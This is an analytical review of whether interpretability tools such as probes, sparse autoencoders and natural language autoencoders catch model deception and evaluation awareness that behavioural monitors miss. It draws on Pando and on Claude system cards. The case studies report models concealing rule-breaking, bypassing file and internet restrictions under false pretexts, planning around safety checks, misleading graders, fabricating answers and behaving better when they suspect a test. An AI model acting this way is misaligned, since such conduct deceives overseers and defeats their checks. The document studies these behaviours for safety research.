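Direct data on joint failures is very scarce. Researchers usually publish a score for each monitor or one score for the pair, but not how many cases both catch, only one catches, or neither catches.

Two monitors' separate scores don't determine how many cases they catch together. At a 1% false alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and their best text monitor caught 55%. Together, two monitors with those scores could catch anywhere from 55% of cases, if the probe caught nothing the text monitor missed, to 98%, if they had no catches in common.

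The researchers also combined the two kinds of monitor, sending the conversations about which the probe was least certain to a text monitor and averaging the two scores. The combination had a higher AUROC than either monitor alone for every text monitor except the strongest. Even a small text monitor that did worse than the probe improved the result, which is good evidence that the two make partly different errors. Adding the probe to the strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, lowered running costs but did not improve AUROC. This fits the idea that a probe adds less as the text monitor improves. The task also favoured text monitors, because the evidence that a conversation is high-stakes is in the text.

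Gao also tested monitors that used both activations and text, and found that activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two settings. The combined monitors still missed many cases. On Models Under Pressure, the high-stakes data from McKenzie's project, the combination had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64.2% of cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On a task of predicting when a model would refuse a request, the AUROC was 0.935 and the detection rate was 71.9%.

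EleutherAI's contest entry comes closer to testing deception. Its text-only detector had a mean AUROC of 0.926 across three model families and two test datasets. Adding signals from the suspect model raised this to 0.945, removing about a quarter of the remaining ranking errors. The added signals improved the detector in five of the six combinations of model family and dataset, and made it slightly worse in the other.

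Most of the gain probably didn't come from activations. The main addition was to show the suspect model its own conversation, ask whether the reply was honest, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The team used a probe only when the conversation involved tools and the text detector had found no factual claims to check. This caution was justified, because all five linear probes the team later examined scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. Such a probe makes different errors from a text monitor, but averaging their scores would give worse results than the monitor alone.

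Hollinsworth and colleagues report the most encouraging figures for internal monitors. They tested agents that had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. One of their probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor did when both were set to a 1% false-alarm rate. So at least 25 of every 100 bad steps were caught by the probe and missed by the text monitor. That is a large share, but the text monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, which might have given many of those steps away. The figure also counts steps rather than whole tasks, so a text monitor that missed one bad step could still have stopped the agent at another.

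The closest evidence on whether probes catch what behavioural checks miss comes from research on factual errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on questions about financial documents, sampling each answer eight times. Disagreement among samples is a common warning sign, so the researchers looked separately at answers on which all eight samples agreed. On these, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single signal from the outputs. The probe caught some errors that the consistency check missed, but it was far from reliable. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another.

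## What internal evidence can show that outputs cannot

An internal check can catch what every behavioural check misses only if a model's internals contain evidence that its outputs don't. Defenders of interpretability expect this to be true of deceptive models. They argue that a capable deceiver can produce any output an honest model would, but has less control over the computations behind its outputs. If both claims are true, the internals should contain signs of deception even when the answers look perfect.

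Amodei made the best-known version of the argument for internal evidence in April 2025. He compared asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be informative, but nobody should rely on it. Experiments had by then shown models lying after somewhat artificial training, but he knew of no solid evidence that a model had deceived people or sought power in real use. He thought this was partly because researchers could not catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions.

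He made a similar argument about misuse. Developers can discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) only by trying prompts until one works. If they could look inside the model, he suggested, they might learn what dangerous knowledge it has and block all jailbreaks systematically. This argument assumes only that the model has knowledge its ordinary answers don't reveal, so it applies even if the model isn't deceptive.

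### How well the premises hold up

A deceiver can fake a single answer, but to pass an audit it has to give honest-looking answers in every situation the auditor sets up. Nanda suggests honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and fine-tuning (further training) that makes a model more truthful or gives it false beliefs that could trick it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the auditor still learns the result from the model's outputs. Nanda doesn't consider these methods highly reliable. So we can reasonably assume that a capable deceiver could pass many behavioural tests, but not that it could pass all of them.

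The premise about internal control has some experimental support. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, in Llama and Qwen models. Each model saw a series of sentences about moral and immoral acts, labelled 0 or 1 according to where its own activations fell along a chosen direction. The model was not told what the direction was. It then had to label a new sentence, or write one that would push its activations towards a given label.

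The models could do both to some extent, and improved with more examples. They did best on a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse on directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in the models' activations. The researchers concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal processing.

This supports the argument for examining models' internals, but the parts that models control best may matter most. A deception probe also uses a direction with a clear meaning. But a model can produce "immoral" activations simply by writing an immoral sentence. A deceiver would have to suppress the signs of a plan while carrying it out, which is probably much harder and which the writing task doesn't test. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that models' ability to report on their internal states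 depends heavily on context, for reasons researchers don't yet fully understand.

Training could teach a model to control what its internals reveal, so Amodei wants developers to keep interpretability results out of training. He warns that even adjusting a training run too often based on those results would gradually leak information about the interpretability test into the model.

Even if both premises are true, researchers need a tool that can find the evidence. A model's activations might contain clear signs of deception in a form that no current probe or SAE picks up.

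### Where the chain of thought fits

The chain of thought falls between a model's answers and its internals. It is output, so a model could leave out anything incriminating, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models will know somebody is probably monitoring their chains of thought. But it is also part of the computation, because the model uses what it has written to produce its answer. On a hard problem, a model may have to write down incriminating steps.

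A model's written reasoning can also be wrong without any attempt to deceive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such explanations as typically unfaithful to the model's computation. Ji-An and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's research, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a mechanism for sums near 92. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described steps it had not used. They found the real mechanism only by examining the model's internal computation.

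A white-box tool may find something that a model's final answers don't show but its chain of thought does. Researchers who claim that a tool found something the outputs didn't show should therefore say whether those outputs included the chain of thought.

### What "unique" could mean

The strongest claim for internal evidence is that no black-box method could recover it, however many prompts a tester tried. This claim would be nearly true of a backdoor triggered only by a long random password, since nobody would guess it. In other cases the claim is very hard to establish, because the failure of every prompt so far doesn't show that the next one would fail.

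A more modest claim is that black-box methods could recover the same evidence, but with more time and effort. If an internal tool can reveal a flaw in an hour that would otherwise take a month of testing to find, a developer could catch the flaw before release instead of after.

Internal evidence can also corroborate what outputs already suggest. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would this change your answer?* that several well-known successes are of this kind. They examined four cases in which NLAs had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour, including Claude's habit of answering English questions in other languages. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. Both models predate the NLA research, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. In every case, the first three guesses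 included the explanation NLAs had pointed to at least 60% of the time.

The researchers could probably have thought of these explanations without NLAs, but they would still have needed a way to tell which guess was right. Corroboration is valuable when behavioural tests can't do this. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about evaluation awareness, which auditors usually suspect before they use an internal tool.

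### The elicitation confounder

Internal evidence can also seem to show something that outputs cannot simply because nobody prompted the model well. In AuditBench, for example, internal tools would have looked essential for exposing one hidden behaviour if the researchers had compared them only with ordinary chat and not with better prompting methods.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. It gives a precise form to Segerie's complaint in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that researchers could probably achieve their goals better without interpretability. They also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions of a model's behaviour:

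Acc\*(D,V,W) − Acc\*(D,V) ≤ √(½·I(Y;W|D,V,X))

The symbols describe an investigator who is trying to predict a model's next answer:

- X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes-or-no answer to it.
- D is the record of the investigator's earlier questions and the model's answers.
- V is the explanation, if any, that the investigator has got the model to give.
- W is the output of the white-box tool.
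- Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has X and the information in brackets.
- I(Y;W|D,V,X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for somebody who already has D, V and X.

The tool can improve the best possible accuracy only if it provides information about the model's answer that the questions, answers and explanation don't. Otherwise, the right-hand side is zero and so is the gain.

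When the tool does provide new information, the limit on the accuracy gain is loose. The formula measures information in nats, and a fair coin toss has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty. The formula allows a tool that supplies only 0.02 nats to raise accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, so it can rule out a gain but can't predict one.

It also applies only to a perfect predictor. A real investigator might miss a pattern in the answers until a tool highlights it. The tool would then improve the investigator's accuracy without adding any information, but a better analysis of the same answers could have done the same.

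### How Pando tests the tools

Pando is a set of 720 model organisms with known decision rules. One takes ten fields describing a car, including its brand, year, price and condition, and outputs whether to buy it. Its planted rule is to output yes if the car is used. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 100,000 examples until it followed the rule at least 95% of the time. Other models classify whether a film is worth watching or whether a request violates a safety policy. The hardest rules are decision trees (branching series of questions) that depend on four fields.

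The researchers trained a third of the models to give only an answer. Another third learned to add a faithful explanation (for the car model, that the car is used). The rest learned to give a false explanation based on fields that had no effect on the decision, such as the brand.

GPT-5.1, acting as an investigator, received ten random inputs with the model's answers and tried to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the proposed rule to 90 more inputs. In some tests the investigator also received the output of one white-box tool for the same ten inputs. In others it received the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by adding "because" to the model's answer and letting the model continue.

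For the used-car rule, for example, the researchers published the tools' output for a white 2016 BMW, which the model chose to buy. This model had learned to give only answers, so it wrote nothing after "because". A method called relevance patching, or RelP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the model's preference for "yes" over "no". The car's condition scored highest, at 7.85, followed closely by the price, at 6.82. The logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a ranked list of words, showed "yes" near the top by the twelfth layer, which was correct but didn't explain the decision. In the published sample of SAE features, the one with the largest estimated influence on the answer was labelled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

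The table shows the percentage of the 90 further answers that each method predicted correctly, averaged over all the rules.

| Information used | No explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
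| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Examples and an automatic search for matching rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. RelP and simple gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input, and they improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points when the explanations were absent or false. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Most of these figures have a margin of error of about two points either way, so the small differences may be due to chance.

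The results for faithful models illustrate the elicitation confounder. RelP improved accuracy by more than six points over the examples alone, which would have looked like a success for interpretability if nobody had asked the models to explain themselves. But the main tests never gave an investigator both a tool and an explanation, so they don't show whether adding RelP to a faithful explanation would have helped.

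Much of the apparent benefit of gradients might have come from a better analysis of the ten known answers. The automatic search in the last row of the table used no internal information. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten answers, and took a vote among the rest. On models with false explanations, it did about as well as RelP and slightly better than simple gradients, although it had the advantage of being designed with the knowledge that every rule was a decision tree.

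RelP did better than the search at finding which fields mattered. On models without explanations, it scored 78.4% on a measure that penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones, compared with 68.0% for the search and 61.6% for the investigator with examples only. Investigators who knew the right fields still struggled to find the exact thresholds, such as the price at which a model changes its answer. On four-field rules, every method was between 57% and 61% accurate, not far above guessing.

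### Why gradients did better than features

Zhong and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing what a model represents from what it uses. The car model has to process the brand, colour and price of every car, so features for all of them may be active even if only the condition affects its decision. An investigator who sees an active feature for BMWs can't tell from that whether the brand affects the decision. Gradients measure how the answer would change if the input changed slightly, which is much closer to what the investigator wants to know.

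To test this explanation, the researchers analysed the importance scores that the tools gave to the two-valued fields, such as condition and colour, in 80 car models. After accounting for each field's identity and value, they found that whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for simple gradients. The figure was below 3% for SAEs and the logit lens. Field identity alone explained nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores.

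Fine-tuning may have made the models a poor match for the SAEs, which other researchers had trained on the original Gemma, but mixing general text into the fine-tuning data didn't noticeably help. Careless use of the tools didn't seem to explain the failure either. An automated research agent tried 78 versions of the investigator over about 25 hours, including some that used SAE features. Its best version beat RelP by only one or two points, and the agent found no new source of information.

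### What Pando implies for larger models

The researchers see their results as a warning, because tools that fail on a small model with ten labelled fields are unlikely to solve harder problems. This argument is persuasive for tasks like Pando's, where the investigator must work out which of several visible facts caused a decision, but less so for an audit that looks for something out of place. An SAE feature for deception that activates during a conversation about cakes could be a useful clue, even if SAE features can't show why a model prefers used cars.

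The training method may also have affected the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the models differently, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had improved most.

Karvonen and colleagues got similar results to Pando's in larger models, mainly Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B, with behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short piece of code, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b". They collected many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the conversation which ones changed the model's behaviour. Giving it activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs as well did not improve its predictions. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but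 NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The researchers did not test gradient methods, the only ones that had helped in Pando.

Neither experiment tests the strongest claim, that internal evidence can reveal something no amount of black-box testing could. An investigator who could keep questioning Pando's models would eventually recover their rules from the answers alone. RelP's lead over the examples alone was about 10 points when the investigator had only three examples, and it shrank as the number rose. Internal evidence therefore reduced the number of questions needed, which is valuable when asking many is impractical.

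Training also taught some of Pando's models to recite false explanations, but it didn't reward any of them for disguising their computations. Pando therefore shows how well interpretability tools work when a model's explanations are misleading, but not whether a model skilled at deception could also mislead the tools.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability is most valuable where no other method can check the answer, as when auditors want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. They regard failure on questions with checkable answers as a bad sign for these harder cases. That inference is fair for tools meant to explain why a model did something, but an auditor may sometimes need to know only that the model had recognised the test.

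## Cases where looking inside a model changed a safety finding

Unlike Pando's researchers, auditors of commercial models can't check their conclusions against a known answer. If a model behaves perfectly in every test, they have to work out whether it would behave as well elsewhere or is only good at recognising tests. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025 and has looked inside several later models to help address it.

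### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

One of Anthropic's tests consists of 100 honeypots, scenarios in which the model works as an agent for an organisation and finds that it could benefit from doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of its replies included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Within days of Sonnet 4.5's release, Fortune (2025) reported that the model often recognised tests and that this could affect its safety.

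Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examines what changed inside the model during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version with the finished one. Several of the features whose activations grew most on tests of misalignment were related to fake or fictional material. The researchers picked out four features, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". For the honeypots, they measured the features on the prompts alone, so the activations were not just a response to suspicions the model had already written down. Feature activations on ordinary documents barely changed.

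To test whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers turned them into steering vectors. They added six more SAE features and four vectors made from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted each of the 14 vectors in turn while the model worked through the honeypots. Subtracting any of them reduced how often the model's output mentioned being in a test. Most vectors led to misbehaviour in 1% to 5% of the honeypots or in none, and the highest rates were 8% to 9%.

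The often-repeated rise in misalignment from 0% to 8% is the highest figure from 14 vectors on one test, and the effect was smaller on others. In a test of research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to one or a few cases in 50. In a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to steering than the finished model, and it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement during training and that the rest was probably genuine.

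The researchers also did not find that the model was plotting to fool them. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios instead of pursuing goals of its own. They suspect that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also stressed that the results don't suggest secret misalignment, since the steered model was at least as well aligned as its predecessors. But even this innocent mechanism would be a problem for auditors, because a model that is reminded of its principles only in tests will look safer than it is.

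### Did steering reveal the misbehaviour or cause it?

Subtracting a vector at every token disturbs a model, which might make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. To check this, the researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the others. The model's remarks about testing decreased less, and it never misbehaved. Disturbance alone therefore probably does not explain the results with SAE features. The control is less informative about the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not match the strengths of those vectors to the control. They also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest effect they could without making the output incoherent. This is a sensible way to find an effect, but it does not measure the effect's size well.

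It is harder to rule out that the vectors mix awareness of tests with something else, such as ethical behaviour. Anthropic accepts this possibility but thinks it unlikely, because neither the pairs of prompts nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct. This argument is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which also makes the model more likely to write words such as "fraud". Suppressing it might make the model less wary of anything dubious, including instructions from a real criminal. The steered model could then misbehave more than the model in ordinary use, which would keep its wariness. It could also misbehave less, if steering removed only part of its awareness of being tested. The 8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use.

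In one scenario, the model plays an AI assistant that has been sharing its company's proprietary techniques with students, and a scheduled compliance scan could uncover this. Without steering, the model refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When researchers subtracted a vector for being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also wrote no reasoning about whether it should delete the files, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic's researchers suggest that steering may have pushed it to take every available action without thinking about the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning.

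Later work on Claude Mythos Preview shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to what steering with it will do. Anthropic studied a case in which the model searched for login credentials it had not been given, and steered it with a feature labelled as unsafe and risky code. Suppressing the feature made the model stop searching and work by ordinary means. Strengthening it also stopped the search, because the model refused it as dangerous.

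Evidence from an unsteered model would avoid these problems. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers collected 1,000 honeypot replies from an early version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activations of their four features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. So the features do seem to influence what the model does naturally, though they explain little of the variation. A stronger check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project of this kind, in which researchers trained model organisms to act differently under evaluation.

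Behavioural evidence had already revealed the basic problem with Sonnet 4.5, because the transcripts showed the model calling the scenarios tests. The programmer Willison quotes a passage from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from a similar set of scenarios because the model had written so often that it was in a test that Anthropic didn't trust them. Behaviour can also help show how much this awareness matters. Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a review of the system card, argues that awareness can't be the main reason for the model's better scores, since it also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use and that it had no way to recognise as tests. Steering added a rough measurement of how much awareness affected behaviour in the honeypots. More realistic honeypots might have provided a better measurement,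 and Anthropic considers them necessary anyway, because even a perfect understanding of a model in contrived tests wouldn't show how it acts in real situations.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had to work out what each SAE feature meant and decide which ones to test. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors could also use NLAs, which describe activations in sentences. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train in a loop:

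1. They run text through the original model and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. They measure the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Training adjusts the reconstructor to shrink this distance, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small one.

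They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from original to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from original to the mean activation)

A pair that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The NLAs in the paper score 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variation.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the loop begins. But the verbalizer also learns to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts before it is rewarded for accuracy,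 and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

A verbalizer could also learn to pass information to its partner in a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

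Invented content is a more serious problem, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. When the researchers checked the descriptions against the text the original model was reading, claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, an NLA describing a passage on Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, which supports the auditors' habit of looking for recurring themes.

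These checks work only for claims about the text, so they can't confirm a claim that the model suspects a test. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might draw conclusions that the original model never drew. Given an activation that represents an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown, it could infer on its own that the scene sounds like a safety test.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down

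Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 on 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of ability. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and used an NLA to describe the activations at those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a second model classified any of its 50 descriptions as referring to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model's classifications 97% of the time.

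By this measure, the rate of awareness was above 5% on ten of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

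The 26% figure could be inflated by false alarms. One positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a false-alarm rate of just 0.6% per token would flag 26% of transcripts if the errors were independent. The low rate in real conversations shows that errors aren't this common everywhere, but they could be more common on text that looks like a benchmark. Some of the descriptions that counted as aware mention the format of SWE-bench by name, and a model could recognise a famous set of programming problems without thinking that it should behave well because of it. The 16% figure matters more for safety, because a model might avoid destructive actions only because it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the rates are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

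The researchers can't directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so they checked whether the NLA's readings changed when that belief should have changed. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance. They also steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and measured awareness rose and fell accordingly on all six tests where they tried this.

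In a third check, researchers edited an NLA's descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change too. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalized, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

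NLAs also miss suspicions that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, they detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long, but even the tokens next to a written suspicion often gave no sign of it. An auditor who relied on the NLA alone would have done worse there than one who read the transcripts.

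A behavioural tester could have asked the model afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation. The researchers accept that this might work, but prefer NLAs for two reasons. Asking could prompt the model to think again and notice clues it had missed, and its answer is useful only if the model is honest. The second reason is stronger, because the NLA's verbalizer might also infer more than the model had.

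In another case, looking inside Opus 4.6 made a finding less alarming. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes ignored its tools' output. In one test, the correct sum was 491, but the testers rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which looked like a lie about the tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Circuit tracing confirmed that the model had calculated the answer in advance and gave it more weight than the tool's. A tester could have learned much of this without looking inside the model, by setting sums too hard for Claude to do unaided. If Claude reported the tool's wrong answers to those, it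 had probably been trusting its own arithmetic on the easier one.

### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that early versions of the model occasionally broke a rule and then tried to hide it. This happened in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. Researchers examined two of the transcripts with SAEs and an NLA.

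In one case, the model had been told not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It came across the answer while working on another problem, submitted it, and concealed how it had got it. No worrying features were active during the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that the model found it by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active while the model prepared its submission. The internal evidence therefore helped to distinguish an innocent mistake from the dishonesty that followed. But a careful reader would have caught the dishonesty without it, because the model's written reasoning had already mentioned how plausible its answer would look.

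The other transcript was more ambiguous. The model bypassed a restriction on which files it could edit, then removed the traces and gave a plausible technical reason. The NLA's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, and a feature for strategic manipulation was active at the same time. This internal evidence contradicts the model's stated reason, which a reader might have accepted from the transcript alone.

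The two tools sometimes give conflicting evidence. In a third incident, a safety check blocked one of the model's actions and the model planned a way around it. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as representing a way around a check, without any sense that this was wrong. If that is correct, an active "secrecy" feature is weak evidence of guilty intent.

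A better behavioural test would have helped more than any of these tools. Anthropic says it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, because its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. People and automated monitors found the incidents in real use, and interpretability work later provided evidence about what the model had been trying to do.

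During training, however, the researchers used internal monitoring alone to pick out some transcripts. They chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), flagged transcripts where these were unusually active, and discarded uninteresting cases, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. In one of the remaining transcripts, the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be scored. A text monitor might also have flagged this transcript, since the actions were visible in it, but Anthropic does not compare the two methods.

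NLA descriptions also pointed to reasoning about graders, the programs or models that score a model's work in training. In one episode, the model did something its instructions forbade and falsely denied it in a note left in its work. According to the descriptions, the note was meant to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about graders. Comparing the note with the work was enough to show that the note was false, but the descriptions also suggested a motive. The researchers did not test whether the reasoning in the descriptions had influenced the model's actions.

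### How often Mythos Preview suspected a test

Anthropic's summary of the card states that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested without writing this down. That figure depends on what counts as a transcript, because the automated investigator in these tests can hold several separate conversations with the model. Unwritten awareness appeared in 28.7% of these conversations, which matches the summary's figure. Awareness of any kind, written or unwritten, appeared in 7.6% of individual turns but in more than half of complete investigations, partly because some investigations ended with open talk about evaluation. In 465 transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using Claude Code, its programming tool, only about 0.3% of turns showed unwritten awareness.

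Anthropic corroborated these readings with a probe for evaluation awareness, but the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA. The card presents four examples, all flagged by both methods, of awareness that the model did not put in writing. In one, the model refuses to help buy enriched uranium and discusses the danger of nuclear weapons without mentioning a test, while the NLA's output describes a safety evaluation. These four examples are the clearest available, so they make the two methods look more consistent than they were overall.

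The suspicion didn't seem to matter much. Scenarios that provoked a lot of it showed no obvious difference in alignment scores. When the researchers steered an early version of the model away from evaluation awareness, it behaved moderately worse, mainly by cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it. It still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 without steering. Anthropic decided that, given its other evidence, a rate of 29% was low enough for it to have a reasonably full understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

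### Claude Mythos 5

By June 2026, Anthropic was using these methods on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that probes ran on every transcript for most of the model's post-training. An automated investigator with an NLA then searched the worrying transcripts for places where the model's internals didn't match its stated reasoning.

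In one transcript, Mythos 5 got round a rule against using the internet. Its visible reasoning described the step as a connection check, but the NLA described it as a deliberate trick. In another, the testers had replaced an image with a placeholder, but the model still described the picture in detail, and the NLA repeatedly described its answer as a fabrication. A behavioural test can easily show that such an answer is false, but it is much harder to tell from the answer whether the model was mistaken or knowingly making things up.

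Some of the discoveries depended heavily on luck. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied from a reference solution and presented the result as good engineering. In another case, the model gave up an exhaustive search after one step. The NLA's descriptions referred to a token budget that was about to run out, although 2.43 million tokens remained. Testers could check whether this explains the early stop by changing the budget the model sees and observing whether it searches for longer.

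Anthropic studied grader awareness in more depth, using another version of Mythos 5. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was often aware that a grader would score its coding work. Usually this awareness was only passing, but sometimes the model seemed to choose its actions to please the grader. Both kinds became more common during training. A monitor that read the chain of thought found the same upward trend but flagged far fewer transcripts, and SAEs did not detect grader awareness at all. Steering against grader awareness mostly changed the model's style, making it less likely to advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. It also lowered the model's reward.

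A behavioural test also provided much of the evidence for this finding. The researchers edited the training prompts to look more like real use, and the habits became less common. But NLA-measured grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits. A tester with only the edited prompts could have found that the model presents its work differently in training, but would have had to guess why.

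The Mythos 5 card also compares internal measures of evaluation awareness (probes and an NLA) with direct follow-up questions on the same behavioural tests. All three methods found high rates of awareness, so asking the model was enough to discover the general problem. But the methods often disagreed about particular transcripts. The researchers suggest that each method may capture a different aspect of awareness, or that the measurements may be noisy or flawed. Until it is known which explanation is right, a positive result on one transcript is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the model suspected a test.

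### Evidence from one developer

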